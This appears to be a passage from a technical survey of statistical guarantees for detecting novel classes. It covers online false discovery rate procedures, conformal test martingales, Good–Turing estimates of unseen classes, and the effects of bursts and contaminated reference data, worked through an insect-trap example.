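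To estimate the false discovery proportion, LORD++ adds up the levels of all tests, as if every input were nominal. SAFFRON adds only the levels of tests with p-values above a constant λ and divides the sum by 1 − λ, as Storey's correction does to estimate the nominal share of a batch. With λ at 0.5 and the same levels, SAFFRON includes only the fifth insect's level, and the final estimate drops from 6.6% to 4.9%. ADDIS also ignores p-values above a second constant, which helps when nominal p-values tend to be too large. With constants of 0.25 and 0.5, its estimate would be 9.5%. Six insects are too few for either correction to be accurate.

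These corrections help most when aliens are common. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) note in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that SAFFRON and ADDIS typically improve on LORD when more than half of the inputs are anomalous. When anomalies were rare in their simulations, all three had the same poor recall.

### Why the alarms stop

Without alarms, the test levels fall towards zero, and eventually even a very strange input cannot trigger one. Researchers call this *alpha-death*. It happens much sooner with conformal p-values, because a p-value from n calibration inputs cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Once the test level is below that, no input can trigger an alarm, and the level can never recover because only an alarm can raise it.

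With 999 calibration insects, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. In the run above, if none of the first six insects had raised an alarm, the test level for the seventh would have been 0.00097, which is below that minimum. When 1% of insects are alien, LORD++ with these settings therefore cannot raise any alarms after the sixth insect in at least 90% of streams. With 99,999 calibration insects, it would reach this point after 122 insects.

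A more slowly decreasing sequence γ delays this but cannot prevent it. The levels before the first alarm sum to at most w, so with w at 5%, at most 50 insects can have a level of 0.001 or more. Adding each new nominal insect to the calibration set lowers the smallest possible p-value, but the test level falls faster. Starting from 999 calibration insects, the procedure would still be unable to raise an alarm by the 53rd insect.

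Randomised p-values help little here, even though they can be arbitrarily close to zero. At a test level of 0.0001, an insect that outscores all 999 calibration insects has only a 10% chance of triggering an alarm, and this chance shrinks further as the level falls.

Rebjock and colleagues deal with alpha-death by changing the error rate. Their *decaying-memory* FDR multiplies the weight of each past alarm by a factor d, slightly below 1, at every new input. They also add a constant η to the weighted number of alarms in the denominator. Old spending then stops counting, so the test level never has to fall below

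βη(1 − d).

If β is 10%, d is 0.99 and η is 1, this minimum is 0.001, so 999 calibration insects are just enough. If η is 0.1 instead, the owner needs 9,999.

This guarantee allows a large share of alarms to be false when alarms are rare. Suppose one insect in 1,000 is alien and outscores the whole calibration set. At a level of 0.001, the trap flags that alien and, on average, about one nominal insect. About half of the alarms are then false, although the decaying-memory FDR is within its 10% target. If there were no aliens, every alarm would be false and the target would still hold, because alarms would be far enough apart for η to dominate the denominator.

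Rebjock and colleagues simulated streams of 20,000 inputs in which the share of anomalies ranged from 0.01% to 90%. As anomalies became rarer, the recall of the standard procedures quickly fell to zero. The decaying-memory rules, with a decay factor of 0.99, still caught a substantial fraction of the anomalies, but their ordinary FDR rose. In another experiment, these rules had about the same trade-off between false alarms and recall as a fixed cut-off. Their advantage is that the owner can set a target in advance without labelled anomalies.

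### Dependence and e-values

The FDR proofs for LORD++ and SAFFRON require each nominal p-value to be independent of all the others. P-values that share one calibration set are dependent, and in a stream each false alarm also raises the next test levels.

In a batch, the positive dependence (PRDS) of conformal p-values was enough to preserve the guarantee. It is less clear whether it is enough in a stream. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *e-GAI* that Fisher (2024) proved FDR control for LORD++ and SAFFRON under PRDS. Lu and colleagues describe Fisher's paper more narrowly, as covering a locally modified LORD++ under certain kinds of dependence.

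Inputs that arrive close together, such as insects from one swarm, may also be related. If dependence extends over at most L inputs, a procedure can wait L inputs after an alarm before adding to its budget. This controls the marginal FDR rather than the FDR. Lu and colleagues simulated blocks of ten inputs with a correlation of 0.8 within each block. SAFFRON exceeded its FDR target, while the version adjusted for local dependence did not.

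E-values, which average at most 1 for nominal inputs, allow much stronger dependence. The *e-LOND* procedure of Xu and Ramdas raises an alarm when an input's e-value is at least 1/c_t, where

c_t = βγ_t × (number of earlier alarms + 1).

The proof bounds how much each false alarm adds to the share of alarms that are false. A false alarm at time t adds 1 divided by the final number of alarms. That number is at least one more than the number of earlier alarms, and the e-value is at least 1/c_t, so the false alarm adds at most βγ_t times the e-value. The average amount added at time t is therefore at most βγ_t. These bounds sum to at most β over the whole stream, however the inputs depend on one another.

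E-LOND sets in advance how much of its budget to use on each input. The *e-LORD* procedure, part of the *e-GAI* framework of Zhang and colleagues, instead uses a share of the remaining budget and adjusts that share after each decision. After an alarm, the same amount of budget allows a higher test level, although the budget itself does not grow. This flexibility requires each nominal e-value to average at most 1 given all earlier decisions, which is stricter than e-LOND's condition. A variant called e-SAFFRON uses budget only on inputs with small e-values.

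Zhang and colleagues applied the three procedures to half-hourly counts of taxi passengers in New York, which include five known anomalies such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. With a target of 10%, e-LORD flagged 47 points, four of them outside the known anomalous periods. e-SAFFRON flagged 46, also with four outside those periods, and e-LOND flagged 33, with two outside.

The e-values in this test were estimated likelihood ratios, which require a model of the anomalies as well as of ordinary traffic. An owner with only a calibration set can build e-values from ranks, but these cannot exceed n + 1, because a nominal input is equally likely to take any of n + 1 ranks and its e-value must average at most 1 over them. Once c_t falls below 1/(n + 1), these e-values, like conformal p-values, cannot raise an alarm.

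### Using labels as they arrive

A taxonomist who examines the insects can label alarms as correct or false. The feedback methods described earlier use these labels to bound the miss rate, but the labels can also improve online FDR procedures.

Lu and colleagues reuse a past input's test level for later tests if the input turns out to be alien, because testing it could not have caused a false alarm. When aliens are rare, few test levels can be reused. In the six-insect run, if the taxonomist immediately confirms that the second and fourth insects are alien, the fifth insect's test level rises from 4.9% to 5.4%.

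Labels also make independent p-values possible. One method compares each new input with all nominal inputs seen so far, including those from the stream, and breaks ties at random. If the nominal inputs are exchangeable conditional on the aliens, their p-values are independent and uniform. The method needs the true label of every input, including those that raised no alarm, before the next one arrives. If a taxonomist supplied all these labels, the trap's alarms would be unnecessary, but the method could suit a bank that soon learns which payments were fraudulent.

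Lu and colleagues tested the approach on four data sets with a target FDR of 30% and 1,000 test inputs per run. The table gives recall. The last two columns show results for refunds combined with a rule that uses past labels to choose among three scoring functions.

| Task | Share of inputs to find | LORD++ | SAFFRON | LORD++ with feedback | SAFFRON with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful job candidates | 69% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 30.8% | 18.1% |
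| People with diabetes | 50% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 16.3% | 12.1% |
| People with high incomes | 25% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Loud aerofoils | 60% | 1.2% | 13.6% | 68.4% | 49.9% |

The average FDR was below 23% in every case. However, the procedures without feedback picked a scoring function at random at each step, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from refunds. The target inputs were also common and belonged to categories that the scoring functions had learned from labelled examples. Lu and colleagues prove their finite-sample guarantee on the marginal FDR only for more cautious versions that earn budget from confirmed false alarms alone.

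OnlineSCI, the method in *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025), uses no budget. It estimates the probability that an input is alien and raises an alarm if this probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises by a step times 1 − β after each false alarm and falls by the same step times β after each correct one. It can therefore settle only where about a share β of alarms are false.

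With a step of j^(−3/4) for the j-th alarm, the setting in their simulation, the actual share of false alarms after N alarms is at most

β + 2/N^(1/4).

This holds for any sequence of inputs, even one chosen by an adversary, but the bound becomes useful only after many alarms. With β at 10%, it is still 30% after 10,000 alarms.

The method can also freeze, because if the threshold reaches 1, it raises no more alarms and so stops updating. The simulation starts with a threshold of 0.5 and a first step of 1, so a single false alarm at the beginning would raise the threshold to 1.4 and end all detection. Humbert and colleagues prove that any useful method with this kind of guarantee has some risk of freezing, and they recommend restarting the algorithm when it freezes.

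In an example with 20 CIFAR-10 images, where cars and trucks were nominal and cats were alien, OnlineSCI raised eight alarms, one of them false. LORD++, SAFFRON and a version of LORD with feedback raised none. In a simulation where 20% of inputs were alien, OnlineSCI came close to the best possible recall when it retrained its classifier after every label. The classifier learns from labelled aliens, so it lacks this advantage when a class first appears.

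### Betting against exchangeability

A *conformal test martingale* combines all the p-values so far into one number instead of deciding about individual inputs. This number is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that each new p-value will be small. Each p-value p multiplies the wealth by h(p), where h is called the *betting function*. The bet is fair if h averages 1 over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

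One such function is

h(p) = ½p^(−1/2).

A p-value of 1 halves the wealth, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Three insects in a row with p-values of 0.01 raise the wealth from 1 to 125.

If the stream is exchangeable, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. This is *Ville's inequality*. To see why it holds, suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stops as soon as the wealth reaches 100. The bets are fair, so the average wealth at any later time is still 1, and at most 1% of such gamblers can hold at least 100. An owner who raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the stream runs and however often the owner checks.

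Each bet is fair only if its p-value is uniform regardless of the earlier p-values. Vovk and his co-workers, who developed these martingales, showed how to achieve this by comparing each input with all earlier inputs and breaking ties at random. Given the set of the first T inputs but not their order, the last input is equally likely to be any of them, so its p-value is uniform. The same argument applies to the remaining T − 1 inputs, and so on back to the first.

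Every input joins the comparison set, so aliens gradually become part of what counts as normal. After 50 aliens have joined 950 nominal insects, the next alien has an average p-value of about 2.5%, even if every alien scores higher than every nominal insect. If the initial comparison set already contains the same mixture as the stream, the sequence is exchangeable and the martingale has no change to detect, even if many of the insects are alien.

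The example bet also stakes too much to work well when aliens are rare. When no aliens are present, it typically loses about 18% of the wealth per insect. If all aliens have p-values of 0.01, they must make up about 11% of the stream before the wealth tends to grow. Betting only a small part of the wealth each time allows it to grow when aliens are rarer, but more slowly.

Past losses cause another delay. After 100 typical nominal insects, the gambler has about four billionths of the initial wealth and needs 15 consecutive p-values of 0.01 to reach 100. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* avoids this by starting a new gambler with 1 at every step and adding up all the gamblers' wealth. If the alarm is set at a total of 20,000, six consecutive p-values of 0.01 will trigger it, no matter how long the stream has run. The guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually occur, but the average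 time before the first is at least 20,000 inputs.

### Separating kinds of change

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change, including harmless drift. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, run two martingales in parallel. One uses only the inputs. The other uses a score that compares the model's prediction with the true label, so it needs labels for the stream. When the first detects a change in the inputs, the second starts to use weighted conformal p-values that correct for covariate shift. The combination of results suggests a cause:

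| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| Rises | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| Stays low | Alarm | Concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs |

The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. A somewhat younger population would be a mild covariate shift, and a much older one would be an extreme shift. A new microbe that affected children severely would cause a concept shift.

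WATCH's diagnoses do not include a novel class. An unknown species with unusual measurements would probably make both martingales rise, which WATCH would diagnose as extreme covariate shift. An unknown species with measurements in the same range as those of known species could instead distort the weights, because WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained on the stream.

Prinster and colleagues measured the average number of inputs, over 200 runs, that their martingales needed to detect harmful concept shifts. For comparison, they tested methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track how often prediction sets miss the true label. The first two methods in the table limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The other two allow one false alarm per 20,000 inputs on average.

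| Data set | Weighted martingale | Direct error tracking | Shiryaev–Roberts, weighted | Direct change detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingales were more than three times as fast as direct tracking under the stricter criterion. Under the weaker one, the advantage was smaller, and there was practically none on the bike-sharing data. Unweighted martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, but only the unweighted ones raised unnecessary alarms when Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless covariate shift. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted version raised no alarm under mild changes in brightness but did raise one when the change was severe.

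The guarantee for WATCH requires correct weights and a condition called *bag sufficiency*, which means that each new observation may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition and claimed that weighted p-values are always independent when the weights are correct, which a counterexample with three observations disproves. Prinster and colleagues state that the condition holds in the covariate shift setting of their experiments. Even then, an alarm may mean only that the classifier estimated the weights badly.

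### What an owner can do with each alarm

An online FDR procedure identifies particular insects for the taxonomist to examine. A martingale alarm indicates only that the stream no longer resembles its past, and the insects with small p-values just before the alarm may include many nominal ones. But a martingale can combine evidence from many moderately unusual insects, none of which would raise an alarm individually. Twelve consecutive p-values of 0.1 would multiply the wealth by about 240 with the example bet, but LORD++ with the settings above would flag none of those insects if they arrived first.

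Neither method bounds the miss rate, because an unknown species may have the same scores as the known ones, and then the martingale does not tend to grow. For the same reason, neither can guarantee how soon it will detect a new species without assumptions about how often aliens arrive and how small their p-values are. The delays that Prinster and colleagues measured apply to the changes they introduced.

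A martingale alarm can still help the owner decide when to call in the taxonomist. If the taxonomist then identifies a random sample of the insects that arrive after the alarm, the owner can use any aliens in the sample to set a threshold with guaranteed recall for that population.

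## Rare, clustered and gradually emerging classes

The recall guarantees assume that aliens are drawn independently from a fixed population. In practice, aliens may belong to classes too rare to appear in any sample, arrive in bursts, or come from a class that did not exist when the owner set the threshold.

### Recall for all aliens and recall for one class

Overall recall is the average of the recalls for each alien class, weighted by how common the classes are. If it is 95%, a class that makes up a share s of the aliens has a recall of at least

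1 − 0.05/s.

A species that accounts for half of the aliens therefore has a recall of at least 90%, and one that accounts for a tenth has a recall of at least 50%. For a species with a share of 5% or less, recall could be zero. If the aliens belong to 100 equally common species, the detector may miss five of those species entirely.

The owner can protect a particular species by setting the threshold from labelled examples of that species alone, so this method can't protect a species that nobody has found yet. Achieving 95% recall with 95% confidence takes 59 examples. If the species makes up 1% of aliens and aliens make up 1% of specimens, the taxonomist has to identify about 590,000 specimens to find that many. Protecting 20 species at once means dividing the 5% risk of failure among them, which raises the requirement to 117 examples per species.

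### Estimating the share of unseen classes

Labelled data contain some information about classes that don't appear in them. If M₁ classes appear exactly once among n labelled inputs, the chance that the next input belongs to an unseen class is about M₁/n. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why the share of future specimens from unseen species can be estimated by M₁/n, where M₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of specimens. If one specimen is removed from the sample and its species does not appear among the rest, that specimen would have been a discovery. This happens only for species seen once, so M₁/n is the share of specimens that would have been discoveries. If 12 species appear once among 1,000 specimens, about 1.2% of future specimens should belong to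 unseen species.

For a classifier trained on every species in the sample, this estimates the alien fraction α without requiring a mixture sample or assuming irreducibility. But the labelled sample must come from the same population as the deployment inputs, so a training set restricted to the species of interest, like the one in the stream survey, does not qualify.

According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for large samples. With 1,000 specimens, the typical error is therefore no more than about 2.5 percentage points. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, gave a PAC-style confidence interval for the true unseen share. One such bound follows from two facts:

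1. The unseen share exceeds its average by more than ε with probability at most exp(−ε²n), a known result that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also uses.
2. Replacing one specimen changes M₁ by at most 2, which limits how far the estimate can fall below its own average.

Together they imply that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

unseen share ≤ M₁/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(2/δ)/n).

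With 12 species seen once among 1,000 specimens, the owner can be 95% confident only that the unseen share is below about 16%. If the owner identifies another 1,000 specimens and 12 of them belong to species absent from the first 1,000, the alien fraction for a classifier trained on the first set is below about 1.9%, with the same confidence.

Relative errors are harder to control. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the unseen share is guaranteed to have a relative error that shrinks to zero. The threshold algorithm of Liu and colleagues is sensitive to relative error.

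### One common unseen class or many rare ones?

*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that results on the unseen share cover only its total size. An unseen share of 1% could be a single species or a thousand very rare ones.

Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, bound the most common unseen class instead. Their data record only whether each species is present in each tray. If a species chosen in advance is absent from n independent trays, the owner can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3/n of all trays. To cover every unseen species at once, when M species are possible, the bound becomes

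ln(M/δ)/n.

With 200 trays and 500 possible species, we can be 95% confident that no unseen species occurs in more than 4.6% of trays. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 920 trays.

Replacing M with the number of species still missing would invalidate the bound, because the same data determine which species those are. Colombi and colleagues derive a valid bound that adapts to the data and is nearly as tight. They also find that stopping rules based on the most common unseen class remain stable when errors create spurious rare categories. Good–Turing estimates lack this stability because every misidentified specimen that gets its own label adds one to M₁.

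### Prediction sets with room for a new class

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Good–Turing estimation in conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels. An ordinary prediction set cannot contain a label that nobody has seen. In one example, the next input has a 50% chance of belonging to a new class, so sets designed to contain the true label 90% of the time do so at most 50% of the time.

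Their method adds a "joker" to the set, a symbol that stands for every unseen class. It removes the joker only when a p-value provides enough evidence that the input's class is not new. The simplest such p-value is

(M₁ + 1)/(n + 1),

which ignores the input's features. A sharper version counts only those classes seen once whose example looks at least as typical of the common classes as the new input does. Inputs from classes seen once thus stand in for inputs from unseen classes.

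The probability that an input belongs to a new class and has a p-value of u or less is guaranteed to be at most u. This bounds missed aliens as a share of all inputs, which is much weaker than a bound on recall. With 12 species seen once among 1,000 specimens, the p-value is always between 0.1% and 1.3%. If the owner sets u to 2%, the test removes the joker for every specimen and misses every new species, yet the guarantee holds because new species make up only about 1.2% of inputs. Ensuring 95% recall would require a u of about 0.06%. No p-value is that small, so every set would contain the joker. Removing the joker from any set while ensuring 95% recall takes about 20 classes seen once, almost the same as the 19 labelled aliens that the ranking argument requires.

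Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target coverage of 80% and between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled images. The method met the target at every sample size, while standard prediction sets fell short when the sample was small. On synthetic data, the standard sets did especially badly on labels seen at most once. Xie and colleagues tune the division of the error budget on the data, which the theorem does not strictly allow.

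*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to states seen fewer than τ times. It reports that about 95% of the probability lies in states seen fewer than five times, both in movement data from wearable sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. This is weak evidence because the result depends on how finely one divides the states. The paper also estimates each state's probability by its share of the sample, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero.

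### When aliens arrive in bursts

Suppose 100 labelled aliens came in five bursts of 20, and the insects in each burst are so alike that they get the same score. The owner sets the threshold at the lowest score. Recall then falls below 95% with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, compared with 0.6% if the 100 aliens were independent. The guarantee on average recall also weakens, because an alien from a new burst has a one in six chance of scoring below all five labelled bursts.

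Insects in a burst are usually similar rather than identical. If the correlation within bursts is ρ, the 100 aliens are worth about

100/(1 + 19ρ)

independent ones for estimating the miss rate at a fixed threshold. This is 34 at a correlation of 0.1 and fewer than ten at 0.5. To restore the PAC guarantee, the owner can pick one insect at random from each of 59 independent bursts. It then covers an insect picked in the same way from a future burst.

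Bursts also disrupt the algorithm that uses clean and mixture samples. If α is 1% in the long run and aliens arrive in bursts of 20, a mixture sample of 10,000 contains five bursts on average. If the bursts arrive at random, about one sample in four contains seven or more. A sample with seven bursts has 140 aliens, but the algorithm still subtracts nominal inputs as if there were 100 aliens. If 98% of nominal inputs score below the threshold, the algorithm would estimate a miss rate of 5% when the true rate is about 32%.

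The Good–Turing estimate fails for a related reason: a species that arrives in bursts rarely appears exactly once. Suppose each insect in a trap has a 95% chance of belonging to the same species as the one before, and otherwise comes from one of 10,000 equally common species. A sample of 1,000 insects will contain about 50 species, so unseen species make up about 99.5% of the population. Only two or three species will appear exactly once, so the estimate of that share will be about 0.25%. Pananjady and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, the error need not disappear as the sample grows.

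The WingIt correction leaves out each insect's neighbours within a window and checks whether the insect's species appears anywhere outside that window. Its mean squared error shrinks roughly like T/n, where n is the number of insects and T is the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the sequence barely depends on where it started. In the trap, T is between 10 and 40 insects, so 1,000 insects give about as much information as 25 to 100 independent ones.

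### Dependence among aliens and among known classes

A burst of aliens doesn't affect FDR control for conformal p-values, but dependence among nominal inputs can. For example, many young larvae from a known species may all score high and raise false alarms together. Such positive dependence may keep the average share of false alarms within its target while making some batches much worse. Under arbitrary dependence, the general FDR bound for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the batch size. For a batch of 1,000, this raises a 10% bound to about 75%.

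An owner who knows that aliens cluster can use this to catch more of them. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, propose the following procedure:

1. Pair each input in the batch with a "mirror" input from a reserved nominal sample, and assign both the same place or time.
2. Compute a conformal p-value for each, and divide both by a weight that is higher where aliens seem more common. The weights may depend on the batch, but they must stay the same if the two members of any pair swap places.
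3. At a cut-off t, count the pairs in which the batch input has the lower value and that value is at most t. Count the pairs in which the same is true of the mirror input.
4. Choose the largest t at which (1 + mirror wins)/(batch wins) is at most β, and flag the winning batch inputs.

A nominal input is as likely to lose to its mirror as to beat it, so the number of mirror wins estimates the number of false alarms. If 60 batch inputs and five mirror inputs win, the estimated share of false alarms is (5 + 1)/60, or 10%. With β at 10%, the procedure needs at least ten alarms before it can flag anything, so it suits a cluster of aliens better than a single one. It also assumes that a nominal insect and its mirror are exchangeable. This assumption fails if known species look different at the sites where the weights are high.

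### Counting aliens without identifying them

A group of aliens can be detectable even when no individual member is. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) gives a lower confidence bound on the number of aliens in a batch.

The method tests, for every subset of the batch, the hypothesis that the subset contains no aliens. Suppose a batch has ten specimens, and the tests reject this hypothesis for every subset of eight or more but not for some subset of seven. Then, with confidence 1 − δ, the batch contains at least three aliens. If it contained two or fewer, its nominal specimens would form a subset of at least eight, and the test on that subset would have rejected a true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most δ. Computational shortcuts avoid running every test separately.

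Simes' test works well when a few inputs are very unusual, while Fisher's test and the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which compares average ranks, work well when many are slightly unusual. Suppose 200 of 1,000 inputs are aliens, and each alien's score is distributed like the higher of two nominal scores, so it has a two in three chance of outscoring a random nominal input. An alien is then at most twice as likely as a nominal input to exceed any threshold, so on average at least two thirds of alarms on individual inputs are false. However, with 1,000 calibration inputs, a rank test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting that the batch contains aliens.

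Magnani and colleagues choose the classifier and the test automatically, using a further split of the data to avoid selection bias. On batches of 10,000 simulated particle collisions, their method revealed considerably more about the number of aliens than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did. In another experiment, an adversary created each alien by generating three nominal points and keeping the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. Five standard tests were ineffective, but a sixth, which estimated the distribution of alien scores from the data, detected the aliens because their scores varied too little.

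A lower bound on the number of aliens in a batch can show that a detector's recall is poor, though it cannot guarantee that recall is good. If a batch contains at least 150 aliens and the detector raised 40 alarms, its recall is at most 27%. The bound assumes that nominal inputs are exchangeable, so a swarm of slightly unusual insects from known classes could inflate it.

### A class that grows slowly

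Suppose a detector catches 95% of the aliens in a stream when the owner sets the threshold. A new species then arrives that looks more like the known ones, and the detector catches only 30% of its members. Once the new species makes up 20% of the aliens, overall recall is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%.

Recall falls below 90% when the new species reaches just 8% of the aliens. But recalculating the original guarantee gives the same result as before, because the threshold, the stored samples, the target miss rate and the confidence level have not changed.

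The problem is also hard to detect from the number of alarms. Detector B raised 2,075 alarms on 9,900 nominal specimens and 100 aliens. If 25 specimens of the new species are added, the detector catches seven or eight of them, and the number of missed aliens rises from five to about 22. The total number of alarms rises only to about 2,082, a small change given that the number of false alarms varies by about 40 from survey to survey by chance alone.

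A taxonomist who examines every alarm will probably notice the new species, because some of its members will have triggered alarms. To estimate how many others the detector accepted, the taxonomist also has to identify a random sample of specimens. The sample needs about 1,200 specimens for a 95% chance of including even one member of the new species. Thresholds based on a window of recent labels can adapt only as fast as new labels arrive.

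The Good–Turing estimate cannot account for the new species, because it covers only classes that could already have appeared in the sample. Xie and colleagues leave changing distributions and streams with a growing list of known labels to future work.

Research on *emerging new classes* develops classifiers that add classes as they appear. SENCForest, an early example from the 2010s, uses random decision trees to detect inputs that may belong to a new class, stores them in a buffer, and updates the model with them when the buffer is full. If the detector catches only 30% of the new species' members, however, the buffer contains the most unusual ones, and the updated model may still assign the rest to known species. ASAT, which retrains its scoring function on expert labels, had a related problem when the type of alien changed.

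Adding a class to the model also changes what counts as nominal. The owner then needs a new value of α, along with calibration and clean samples that include the new class in its current proportion.

Conformal test martingales that compare each input with all earlier ones are slow to detect gradual growth. If the new species' share of the stream rises steadily from zero, its current share is always twice its average share so far, so even if all its members outscore every known insect, the smallest p-values are only about twice as common as in an unchanged stream. A species that suddenly arrives at its full share causes a much larger excess of small p-values at first.

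### How each guarantee fares

In the table, "holds" means that the stated bound remains valid, even if the detector catches fewer aliens.

| Guarantee | Rare aliens | Aliens in bursts | Nominal inputs in bursts | Gradually emerging class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, from labelled aliens | Holds overall but not for each class; needs more specimens | Fails unless the owner counts bursts instead of insects | Holds; the threshold does not use nominal scores | Fails; the labelled aliens do not represent the new class |
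| Recall, from clean and mixture samples | Weakens; the required sample grows as 1/α² | Fails; the number of aliens in the sample varies too much | Fails; the proof needs independent draws | Fails; the alien distribution changes |
| FDR in a batch | Holds, but the limit on how small p-values can be may prevent any alarm | Holds; aliens may depend on one another | Weakens; the general bound is much larger | Holds, but recall can fall unnoticed |
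| FDR in a stream (LORD++, SAFFRON) | Holds, but test levels may fall too low for any alarm | Holds if nominal p-values stay independent | Fails; SAFFRON exceeded its target in a simulation | Holds, but recall can fall unnoticed |
| False alarms of a martingale | Holds, but the wealth may never grow | Holds; a burst speeds up detection | Fails; a swarm of known insects can trigger an alarm | Holds, but detection is slow |
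| Good–Turing bound on the unseen share | Holds for the total but not as a relative error | Fails; too few classes appear exactly once | Weakens; the sample contains less information | Fails; the class did not exist when the owner took the sample |

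## How often deployment meets the assumptions

None of the studies discussed here reports how often a deployed detector achieved the error rate its theorem guaranteed. Most of the available field evidence comes from wildlife cameras and insect traps. It concerns how well classifiers recognise known species, so some further calculation is needed to see what it implies for detecting novel classes.

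### Is the reference set clean?

Conformal p-values and the threshold algorithm of Liu and colleagues both need a reference set that contains only known classes. But a taxonomist may misidentify some reference specimens, and a bank's file of legitimate payments may include undetected frauds.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyzed how such hidden aliens affect a test of a single input. Hidden aliens usually have high scores, so they raise the p-values of new inputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration specimens are aliens, and the owner raises an alarm for any input that scores within roughly the top 2% of the calibration scores. If ten of the top 20 scores belong to hidden aliens, only ten of the 950 nominal specimens score that high, so the false alarm rate is about 1% instead of 2%.

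For n_0 nominal inputs and n_1 hidden aliens, their general bound for a nominal test input is

P(p ≤ t) ≤ t − (n_1/(n_0 + 1)) × (1 − t − A),

where A is the average share of hidden aliens that score at or below the alarm threshold. The test is too cautious when A is less than 1 − t, which is the usual case for a reasonably accurate detector. Bashari and colleagues warn that low-scoring aliens can have the opposite effect and inflate the false alarm rate. But A cannot exceed 1, so the bound keeps this inflation small. With 5% contamination, a 2% test has a false alarm rate of at most about 2.1%.

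Contamination mainly reduces recall. Bashari and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs as nominal inputs, took aliens from six other image collections, and contaminated both the training and the calibration data. The table gives averages for a target false alarm rate of 1%. The last two columns show how many more aliens the detector caught than with the contaminated calibration set.

| Contamination | False alarm rate, contaminated set | False alarm rate, top scores removed unchecked | Extra aliens caught, perfectly clean set | Extra aliens caught, 50 labels |
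|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 55% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 96% | 79% |

The third column shows why an owner should not delete the highest-scoring calibration inputs without checking them. Some are nominal, and deleting those makes the remaining set look more ordinary than the known classes really are. The method in the last column has an expert label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and removes only the confirmed aliens. It kept the false alarm rate at or below 1%. Using the same 50 labels on a small random calibration set detected no aliens, because the smallest possible p-value was then about 2%.

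*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports the same pattern in particle physics. As the share of signal events in the reference set rose from 0 to 10%, the p-values of ordinary background events became steadily more conservative.

### Contamination can silence an FDR procedure

Bashari and colleagues measured errors for single inputs. The effect on FDR procedures can be much more severe when aliens are rare. Suppose aliens make up a share α of the batch and a hidden share c of the reference set, score alike in both, and are perfectly separated from nominal inputs by the detector. Take a threshold that a share u of the aliens and no nominal inputs exceed. Then a share cu of the reference set and a share αu of the batch lie above it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure treats every reference input as nominal, so it estimates that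 a share c/α of the alarms is false. If c is below α, lowering the threshold enough to include nominal inputs raises this estimate.

In large samples, the procedure raises alarms only if the contamination rate c is at most αβ. With an alien fraction of 1% and a target FDR of 10%, the reference set can contain at most one hidden alien per 1,000 specimens. If contamination reaches 1%, the reference set and the batch have the same distribution, and the procedure raises any alarm in at most 10% of batches. The owner would usually see no alarms and might conclude that the survey contained no new species.

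The threshold algorithm of Liu and colleagues errs in the other direction. If the owner knows α and the clean sample contains a share c of typical aliens, the estimated miss rate at any threshold becomes

F_a + ((1 − α)c/α) × (F_0 − F_a).

For an admissible detector, this is never below the true miss rate F_a, so recall stays above its target, but the false alarm rate can be very high. At α = 10%, 1% contamination and a target miss rate of 5%, even a perfect detector with unlimited data would raise alarms for 44% of nominal inputs. With the same contamination and target, it would do so for about 95% at α = 1%.

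An owner who estimates α from the same two samples can do better than one who knows it. The smallest alien fraction that explains the data is then (α − c)/(1 − c), or 9.1% in the first example. If the aliens are irreducible, subtracting the contaminated sample using that fraction gives exactly F_a, because the error in the estimate cancels the error from contamination. The errors don't cancel if the hidden aliens differ from those at deployment, for instance because the taxonomist always confuses one species with a known one. Thresholds set from labelled aliens avoid the problem because they don't use a clean sample.

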